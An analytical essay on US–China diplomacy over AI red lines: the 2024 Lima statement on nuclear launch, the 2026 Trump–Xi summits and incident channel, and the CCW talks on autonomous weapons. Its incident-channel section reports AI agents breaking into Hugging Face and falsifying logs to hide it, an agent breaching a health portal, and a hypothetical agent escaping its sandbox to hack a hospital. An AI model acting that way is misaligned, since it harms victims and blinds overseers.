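Sullivan presented the agreement as proof that the two countries could manage risks together while competing, and the circumstances support him. At the same meeting, Xi attacked American export controls, which he called by Washington's own phrase, "small yard, high fences", and Biden defended them. Xi also listed four "red lines" that he said the United States must not challenge, including China's right to development. Sullivan told reporters that the administration would keep the controls for the rest of its term and urge its successors to keep them, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). China accepted an American proposal about AI without any visible American concession on export controls, the issue China had raised in Geneva.

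Agreeing also risked friction with Russia, which Sullivan writes had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Moscow and Beijing. China agreed anyway, so its leaders were not simply refusing every American proposal that might be a trap.

Neither side seems to have given up a capability it wanted. When asked in Lima whether the threat was imminent, Sullivan said he was not suggesting that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Before the Geneva talks, Scharre had called human control "a low bar to clear." Political leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, since a machine that can start a nuclear war takes away their most important power.

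On this view, the race explanation predicts the Lima statement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a ban that slows neither side is worth keeping even if the rival ignores it. For example, an American president who completely distrusts China still has no reason to let an AI system launch missiles.

An automated launch system might, however, be useful to a state that fears a disarming strike. If an attack could kill a country's leaders before they responded, a system that retaliates without them would make the attack less tempting. The Soviet Union built such a system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which reportedly remains in use. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads in 2024, and some Chinese military authors feared that AI would make the country's forces easier to find. If Chinese planners wanted to keep the option of automatic retaliation, the Lima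 statement was a real concession. There is no public evidence that they wanted to keep it, but little is known about how China would use AI in nuclear command.

China's reasons for not making the statement earlier therefore matter. If it was reluctant to give up a military option, then the Lima statement is a case of a rival accepting a limit on something it valued. If it was reluctant for other reasons, it may have given up nothing it valued by accepting the limit, and the delay has a different explanation.

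Sullivan gives two such reasons: China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and it did not want to separate itself from Russia. His account is plausible but one-sided, and he has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won. When a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had moved, he replied only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

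China's response to other American proposals at the time is better evidence. In November 2023 the United States suggested that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that six months later China had given no substantive reply and had declined a further meeting. None of these measures would have required China to give up any weapons. China already had a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it evidently did not object to such notifications in principle.

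Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, offered an explanation in June 2024, saying China was reluctant to have any discussion suggesting that it might limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal, though it might be willing to discuss AI. A hotline or a sentence about human control would concede little by itself, but it could lead to talks about warheads, and the Pentagon expected China to double its warheads to 1,000 by 2030. Sullivan would have confirmed China's suspicion that such talks would follow when he described the agreement in Lima as a basic principle to "build from" and said nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps.

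The delay therefore most likely happened because Chinese officials worried about the further demands the sentence might lead to, rather than about the sentence itself. Simple models of an AI race leave this out because they include only the disadvantages of the ban itself. The worry supports the race explanation, since it was about losing ground to a rival later on. But it also means that a prohibition can be hard to negotiate even when it disadvantages neither side, if one side distrusts the other and sees the prohibition as the first of several.

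China may also have agreed when it did because Biden was about to leave office. Trump had won the presidential election less than two weeks before the Lima meeting, and the Chinese overview says Biden and Xi concentrated on cooperation and on managing differences during the American transition. Beijing may have wanted to leave relations in good order. A non-binding promise to a departing president also carried little risk, because his successor might not use it to demand more.

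This evidence suggests that China gave up some diplomatic comfort at Lima but probably no capability it wanted. The Lima statement refutes the loose claim that the United States and China are too hostile to agree on any limit on AI, but not the strong version of the race explanation, which is about binding prohibitions. A harder test would be a limit on AI in early warning or targeting, where each military expects to gain an advantage.

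### The dialogue lapses, then Washington shows interest again

In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said. During the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue with China, but he told the Los Angeles Times that their view was "far more laissez-faire" and that they did not seem particularly interested.

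Chinese suspicion cannot explain the incoming administration's lack of interest, because Beijing had already agreed to use the channel again. The administration could have held the second round of talks without accepting any limit. It may have seen talks as pointless because of its belief that the United States had to win the race, or because of its general dislike of AI regulation. In January 2026 Sullivan was still calling for sustained, senior-level talks, and the only AI session he mentioned was the one in Geneva. He also told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that Trump and Xi should direct their officials to hold similar talks that year.

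The administration became interested in spring 2026, shortly before Trump's state visit to China. Officials told the Los Angeles Times about quiet discussions of an emergency channel for AI. The newspaper attributed the discussions to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. A senior official said the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" but had not yet decided what form the channel would take.

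The rivalry had not eased. A month earlier the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, although it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the newspaper that American policymakers still had almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. But AI now looked more dangerous to both governments. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a greater fear of disaster can make restraint worthwhile even if the two sides trust each other no more than before. The new interest in a communication channel showed only that both governments might be willing to talk, because a channel requires no restraint.

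## The three Trump–Xi summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed AI each time, and every meeting produced a new announcement. The results were a dialogue, a plan to warn each other of AI incidents and, by the American account, an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions. The United States tightened its chip controls in the same period, so the summits are a good test of what the two governments will agree to while they compete.

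### Beijing in May

The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol" for AI, particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to an AFP report carried by TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The next Tuesday, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". In the remarks AFP quoted, he mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors.

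Bessent was probably thinking of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed both governments. Anthropic had withheld it from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. A criminal group with a copy could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones, so both governments had reason to keep such models away from outsiders, however little they trusted each other. They could do so without slowing their own work. The shared danger from such groups, which a two-player model of the race leaves out, may be why an administration that had let Biden's dialogue lapse now wanted to talk.

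A strict protocol would have conflicted with China's promotion of open AI, though. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can keep a downloadable model away from criminals. If a Chinese model became as good at hacking as Mythos, Beijing would have to stop its release. The protocol seems to have gone no further, since the announcements in September and November were about incidents and military decisions.

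Mythos also changed how both sides saw their positions in the race. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Some had said they might never catch their American competitors. A country that doubts it can catch up has more to gain from limits on the leader, so Beijing may have become more interested in talks for reasons unrelated to safety. According to the newspaper, China has often used claims of being behind to win concessions. American officials came to believe that agreements on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity had put American companies at a disadvantage. Washington therefore had reason to be wary of what Beijing would ask for, even though Mythos had given it a reason to talk.

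Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the new talks might be broader than those of 2024 and could cover, for example, the effect of AI on youth employment. He thought that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That would be a change from the 2024 talks in Geneva, where the Chinese side raised chip exports.

### Washington in September

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI alongside trade shortly before Xi's state visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents. The United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

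The White House then announced a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. China confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That was some progress, because China had given no substantive reply when the Biden administration proposed a crisis hotline.

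The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Two months later, in the Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi still referred to "artificial intelligence", while in the fuller version, Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence". This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about American accounts of what both leaders agreed, even though the name itself is unimportant.

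Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote almost at once that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Neither objection prevented an agreement to exchange views and report incidents.

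In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said they were establishing the incident channel, so it was apparently not yet working six weeks after the summit.

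### How an incident channel would work

The September announcement did not define an incident, but experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested several kinds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

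Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both countries' leaders should quickly be told of anything that affected nuclear command systems.

The channel also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought each would need technical staff, either at an existing AI safety institute or at a new regulator.

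Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment at an American company and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice and tell an American agency. If the agency's staff judge the incident serious enough, they contact their counterparts in China, who warn the hospital and tell China's leaders that the intrusion was an accident. Without this notice, Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American computers and conclude that the United States had ordered it.

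Each of these steps can fail. A company may learn of an incident too late if agents hide their activity, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do by falsifying logs. The victim may discover the incident first, in which case Beijing would use the channel to ask about it before Washington had given any notice. The company may also stay silent if no law obliges it to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to report serious incidents in the Paris declaration of November 2026, but that promise is voluntary and no Chinese company is known to have made it.

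The other difficulty is trust, because a government that had ordered an attack could report it as an accident. A notice is therefore only useful if the recipient can check some of it. Checking requires technical details about the model and how it got in, which a company and its government want to keep from a rival. A detailed notice might also reveal that a model is more capable than the other side had thought. Triolo said the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides have published no rules for protecting it.

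### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen, where they were attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

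In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi instead says the two countries should strengthen coordination against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His statement covers all AI but does not mention military decisions, and it describes what the countries should do rather than something they agreed to do. The readout does record an agreement elsewhere, saying that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it records none on AI.

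No American document fills the gap. On the day of the meeting, the White House had not yet released a readout, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump said less than Bessent, telling NBC only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

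The two governments could have published a joint text if they had wanted to. That same day they issued a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and all three governments published similar versions of it (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The declaration's four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, immunity for state officials and nuclear risks. Russia had earlier resisted language on human control of nuclear weapons, which may be why the declaration omits AI. But Russia could not have stopped the United States and China from issuing a sentence of their own, as they had in Lima in 2024.

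Bessent's account is still plausible. He was leading the American side of the AI talks, and Chinese diplomats had already called for human control of AI and warned against weapons that operate without human intervention. But he was also describing one of the trip's major achievements, and the trip had produced few tangible results. Most likely the presidents did discuss the subject and agreed in general terms, and Bessent worded their agreement more precisely than they had.

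Even Bessent's wording is vague. An officer who spends two seconds approving a target chosen by a machine is "involved" in the decision. "Major" could mean an invasion, or any strike that kills someone. In the same interview, Bessent also gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". That would permit an AI system to choose every target once the operation had begun.

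Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay in human hands, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on AI recommendations. He expects deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

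Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, and an exchange was due by November under the September announcement. Neither government appears to have announced a session, unless the presidents' own conversation counts as one.

### How far these steps are from a red line

The summits produced a plan for a channel and, if Bessent is right, an understanding, but only a binding prohibition would be a red line. If a Chinese military AI system started an attack on its own, Beijing would be expected to use the channel to tell Washington that the attack was an accident. With an understanding, both presidents would also have said that such an attack should not happen, so Washington could accuse Xi of going back on his word. Under a binding prohibition, China would have broken international law, and it should have prevented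 the attack by not deploying the system.

Rivalry over chips did not stop the two sides from discussing AI safety. The new rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, after China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, yet the Chinese readout did not mention chips. The state-run Global Times (2026) reported Beijing's objections to the rule alongside Xi's call for coordination on AI safety, and quoted a Chinese economist who said the two sides had to manage such differences. Chinese officials had treated American AI proposals as traps in 2024, but by late 2026 they were at least willing to keep their complaint about chips separate from the safety talks.

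These steps are consistent with the strong version of the race explanation, because none of them slows either country's AI development. Exchanging views takes an official's time, and reporting an accident means some loss of secrecy and some embarrassment. Bessent made the same point when he said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

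But if the understanding really requires neither side to give up anything, fear of falling behind does not explain why it is unwritten. Under the race explanation, such a ban should succeed, yet this one went no further than a television interview. Kratsios's objection to global governance is not a good explanation either, since a promise between two governments needs no international body. Indifference might explain it, or the presidents may not have settled what they meant and a written text would have exposed the disagreement.

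The other possibility is that following the understanding would put a country at a military disadvantage. Liao says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A rule that gave a human real time to think before every military decision would remove some of that advantage, and a country that kept the rule could lose to one that ignored it. Two rivals that liked the principle but wanted to keep their options open would then be expected to leave it vague and unwritten. This reading supports the race explanation more, and Liao's point about speed makes it more likely than Bessent's remark suggests, but it rests on one analyst's description of only the Chinese military.

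### The most the relationship allows, or a beginning

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to as much as the relationship allows, because China still believes it can catch up. He does see some value in dialogue, which could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

Others expect more from small steps. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit mattered because it set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. If the incident channel gets staff and a reporting threshold, officials on both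 sides will have to agree on what counts as a dangerous AI event, and a treaty would need a similar definition.

Some opponents of limits evidently also believe that small steps lead to larger ones. Kratsios would not have needed to warn against a drift towards global governance if he thought the dialogue could go nowhere. Similarly, China probably hesitated over the Lima statement because it feared the demands that might follow. Such fears make each small step harder to agree on, but they also suggest that the steps can matter.

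The record of 2026 fits McGuire's view better so far. The talks widened from non-state actors to accidents and then to military decisions, but the commitments did not become firmer. Both governments mentioned the September channel in their announcements, while the November understanding has no agreed text. Six months is a short time for diplomacy, so this does not show that the talks have reached their limit. A stronger sign of progress would be a shared definition of an incident, or a second meeting of technical officials who stay in their jobs when presidents change.

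Much still depends on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A successor could drop an oral understanding even more easily than the Geneva talks.

Trump and Xi expected to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Stan reports that the United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Reuters expected the two presidents to deal mainly with tariff cuts and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

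## The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

If fear of falling behind stops governments from accepting limits on any use of AI, it should stop them from accepting limits on autonomous weapons. An army without these weapons could lose a war to one that has them, and a state that broke a ban would be hard to catch. Governments have discussed limits at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they again failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty. But Russia did more to prevent negotiations than the United States or China did, and those two countries agreed on some points.

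### What the weapons are and why a ban is hard to check

An autonomous weapon is usually described as one that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone sent to a stretch of road to destroy any tank it finds there is autonomous, because nobody approves the attack on each particular tank. If a pilot instead watches the drone's camera and decides when to fire, the drone is not autonomous, however much software helps to fly it.

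Armies have good reasons to want autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone is of little use once the enemy jams its radio link, but an autonomous one can keep operating. One soldier can also launch many autonomous drones at once.

An autonomous drone and a human-controlled one may look identical and differ only in their software, which an army could install the night before a battle. Inspectors who found nothing suspicious could therefore never be sure the weapon would behave the same way in a war. Most explanations predict that a ban will fail under these conditions, so who blocked it is more informative than the fact that it failed.

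### How the consensus rule works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981. The convention is a framework for separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects.

The parties can still agree to ban a weapon under the rule. In 1995 they adopted a protocol that prohibits blinding laser weapons, and the United States, China and Russia all later joined it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread.

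A state can stay out of any protocol, so it needs a veto only to stop other states from binding themselves. Fear of falling behind is a strange reason to do that, because in a prisoner's dilemma a government does best when its rivals accept limits and it doesn't. Russia, for example, could have let the others write a protocol and then refused to join. But a treaty can put pressure on states outside it, by stigmatizing a weapon or leading foreign suppliers to stop making parts for it, and a government that wants to keep the weapon may block the treaty for that reason.

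### The expert group and its draft text

A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave it three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. A month earlier, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called for a treaty to be concluded by 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized the parties for agreeing to work until 2026 without negotiating a treaty. The campaign suspected that some states wanted a long mandate so as to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

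The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept updating it. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for rules that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, and restrict all others.

States disagreed about which weapons to cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted that the text apply to "lethal" systems. Most states wanted to delete the word, because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and a government could claim that a system built to destroy vehicles was not lethal. The United States and Israel at first supported a compromise that would have kept the word but made clear that systems like these were still covered. The dispute was between leading military powers, including both the United States and China, and most other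 states.

States divided differently over human control. Most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the amount of control to vary with the situation. An officer might have to supervise a weapon closely in a city but less closely in an empty stretch of sea. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance but denied that the law required it, while India and Israel had reservations about the phrase itself.

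The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. All 128 parties agreed to the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the text describes the weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable and reliable. It also covers only humanitarian law, not the human rights law that would matter if police used such weapons.

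By then 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, supported moving to negotiations. Just over 40 states had supported this at the start of the March session, according to Reaching Critical Will (2026). Before the November conference began, a majority of the parties therefore wanted to negotiate, but a majority was not enough to start negotiations.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

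The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The United States wanted five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaty banning cluster munitions, replied that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

Russia began by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union, which forced the states to talk informally. It later demanded changes to parts of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says diplomats at the talks accused Russia of filibustering but thought the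 American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept. Activists blamed both Russia and the United States for the lack of stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November with a much weaker mandate. The expert group has two more years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and it will recommend whether that instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate goes further than the last one, which asked only for elements of an instrument, but the parties have still not promised that the instrument will be binding.

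In Shenzhen that same week, Trump and Xi discussed human control of military decisions. The American delegation in Geneva mentioned their discussion but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

### Four years of votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but its votes show where states stand when no state can block the result. The figures below are for its resolutions on autonomous weapons. They show the final votes for 2023 to 2025 and the October vote in the disarmament committee for 2026.

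| Year | In favour | Against | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | For | Not against | Against |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | Against | Not against | Against |

The American switch in 2025 followed the change of president. Bruun and colleagues also mention increased geopolitical tension and objections to the text as likely reasons. Rivalry with China had been intense under Biden too, so it doesn't explain the timing well. It is an even poorer explanation for another American vote on the same day in December 2025, against a resolution on military AI. That resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges, which would not have required the United States to give up any weapon. China was not among the five states that opposed the resolution or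 the five that abstained. The exchanges took place in Geneva the following June and produced no consensus on what to do, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

The large majorities overstate support for a binding treaty, because a government can vote for negotiations and still try to keep the outcome non-binding. The 2025 resolution asked states only to complete the draft "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called for negotiations, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the only opponents. In Geneva a month later, however, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a binding treaty.

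### What China would ban

China went further than the United States in 2018, when it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. But it means something very narrow by the term. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

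- The weapon carries enough explosive, or has some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China's ban apparently covers only weapons with all five characteristics. The drone that hunts for tanks along a road has the first and arguably the second, but it lacks the third if its operator can call it back. It lacks two others either way, because it attacks tanks rather than everything it meets and its software need not change after launch. The ban would therefore allow it, although nobody approves its targets.

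Few armies would want a weapon that has all five, since it could attack their own soldiers and nobody could switch it off. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The paper still accepts weapons with a high degree of autonomy, as long as they stay under human control and a person can suspend them at any time. The Chinese military would thus give up very little under the ban.

In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, China supported a new protocol or was at least willing to accept one. It could still have insisted on its own definition during the negotiations, so its position doesn't show that it would have given up useful weapons. This fits the race explanation, which predicts that a power will accept limits that don't require it to give up anything useful. But the talks never tested whether China would refuse a broader ban, because Russia and the United States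 objected first.

### Did China drive the American refusal?

There is good evidence that competition with China increased American interest in these weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. The national commission led by Eric Schmidt had advised against a global ban in 2021, partly because it doubted that Russia or China would comply. This is the reasoning of a country in the trust game that defects because it expects its rivals to defect.

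The American delegation also wanted a narrower text and denied that the law requires human control, objections that have little to do with whether China would cheat. A country that has spent heavily on advanced weapons has reason to resist new legal limits that would apply in all its wars, including those against much weaker opponents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, American forces used AI-enabled targeting in the war with Iran. The weapons in that war may have had human operators, but a broad treaty could restrict the next generation of weapons.

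Rivalry with China therefore probably made the United States more reluctant to accept a binding treaty. It is hard to say how much more, because the United States was already among the states blocking talks when its worries about Chinese AI were fairly new. Busby and Cuthbertson (2018) reported in *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* that the United States blocked them alongside Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia.

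### Russia, India, Israel and the American allies

China is absent from that 2018 list and from later ones. RT's *UN talks on killer robots fail* (2021), which cites Reuters, names the United States, Russia and India among the states that blocked progress at the previous Review Conference. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds Israel to those three and accuses all four of repeatedly using the consensus rule to stop negotiations. China's absence from these lists is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks, because under a consensus rule a government that dislikes a treaty can stay quiet as long as another government objects.

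Russia's position seems to owe more to its war in Ukraine than to the rivalry between the US and China. The Stop Killer Robots campaign says armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in that war. Officially, Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. South Korea faces North Korea, which boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo shortly before the conference. Israel has used AI-enabled targeting in Gaza. India has to consider Pakistan as well as China, although Pakistan was one of 42 states that declared in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate.

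The security dilemma may well explain much of this resistance, but through several regional rivalries rather than one global race. Even if the United States and China had settled their differences, Russia would still have been at war and South Korea would still have had a hostile neighbour.

Even if the United States and China had agreed on a protocol, Russia could still have blocked it under the consensus rule. Russia didn't need American support to object. It voted against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which the United States voted for.

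The other states could have avoided the veto by going to the General Assembly or negotiating outside the UN, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bruun and colleagues found that most still preferred the CCW in 2025. In Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), diplomats gave one reason, warning that a ban would be of little use if the states that produce the weapons stayed out. Support from the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, would have answered much of that objection, even if Russia had stayed out. Their disagreement therefore did more to prevent a separate treaty than to prevent a CCW protocol.

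### Whether the two powers give the others cover

Defenders of the race explanation can reply that other states resist partly because the United States and China refuse. A middle-sized power has little reason to restrict its own forces if the strongest powers don't restrict theirs, and it can let them take the blame. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* makes this argument about the 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, saying there was "little doubt" that the two powers' refusal to sign had helped make other countries hesitate.

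The summit series that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023 allows a rough test of this. At the first summit, in The Hague, the United States and China both endorsed a non-binding call for responsible use, along with about 60 other countries. In Seoul in 2024, China dropped out, but the United States stayed and the total remained at about 60. In A Coruña, Spain, neither endorsed the text, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did. Endorsements therefore fell only when the United States also declined. The American refusal can't account for the whole drop, though, because the texts changed between summits and some delegates in Spain blamed strained relations between Europe and Washington.

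The votes in New York suggest a smaller effect. When the United States switched sides in 2025, the number of states in favour fell only from 166 to 164. But voting for a resolution doesn't restrict a state's army. In Geneva, where a binding treaty was at stake, the six countries named as resisting one alongside the United States were all US military allies. They may not have wanted legal limits that didn't also bind the American forces fighting beside them. Head Topics reports that France was trying to combine binding and non-binding rules, so at least one of the six was looking for a compromise.

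The reply is therefore somewhat persuasive, but mostly about American allies and hardly at all about Russia. It also supports the race explanation only to the extent that the United States refused because of China. If Washington refused mainly because it dislikes international limits on its forces, the cover this gave its allies was not mainly a result of rivalry with China. The expert group's new mandate still requires consensus, so Russia can block the result in 2028 even if the United States, its allies and China all agree.

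## Prohibitions that would have cost little and were still not agreed

If fear of falling behind is the main obstacle to AI red lines, the United States and China should have agreed on prohibitions that take nothing from either. Three items on the Global Call's list seem to fit, as they would stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, generating child sexual abuse material, and passing itself off as human. Both powers have long belonged to a treaty that bans child sexual abuse images in terms broad enough to include AI-generated ones. Both had also endorsed the principle of keeping AI from launching nuclear weapons, but the United States then voted against a non-binding text on the subject and China abstained.

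### What makes a prohibition cheap

This section counts a prohibition as low-cost if it meets three conditions:

- Both powers already forbid the conduct or have publicly said they will not engage in it.
- Obeying the ban would not slow either country's AI development.
- Neither power would lose a weapon or an intelligence tool that it values.

The condition about development matters most for the race explanation. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a ban that doesn't slow development is worth obeying whatever the rival does. The other two conditions are needed because a government can value a capability for reasons unrelated to speed.

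How much a ban would burden developers can depend on its wording. An honest developer could easily comply with a ban on making child abuse images with AI. A ban on releasing any model that could make them would be a much heavier burden, because users can strip the safeguards from downloaded models, and Chinese companies release many of their best models for download. The Global Call for AI Red Lines mixes light and heavy requirements in its proposed line on children's safety, which starts with abuse material but also includes compulsory impact assessments before child-facing systems are released and continuous monitoring afterwards. Only the narrow ban on abuse material is a fair test of whether rivalry prevented agreement even on rules that would burden developers little.

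### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Congress made it American policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear orders. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated a broader Biden-era promise to keep a human in the loop for informing the president's decisions as well as executing them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists no law for China, only the Lima statement of 2024 and a white paper of November 2025, which says all relevant weapons systems should be under human control.

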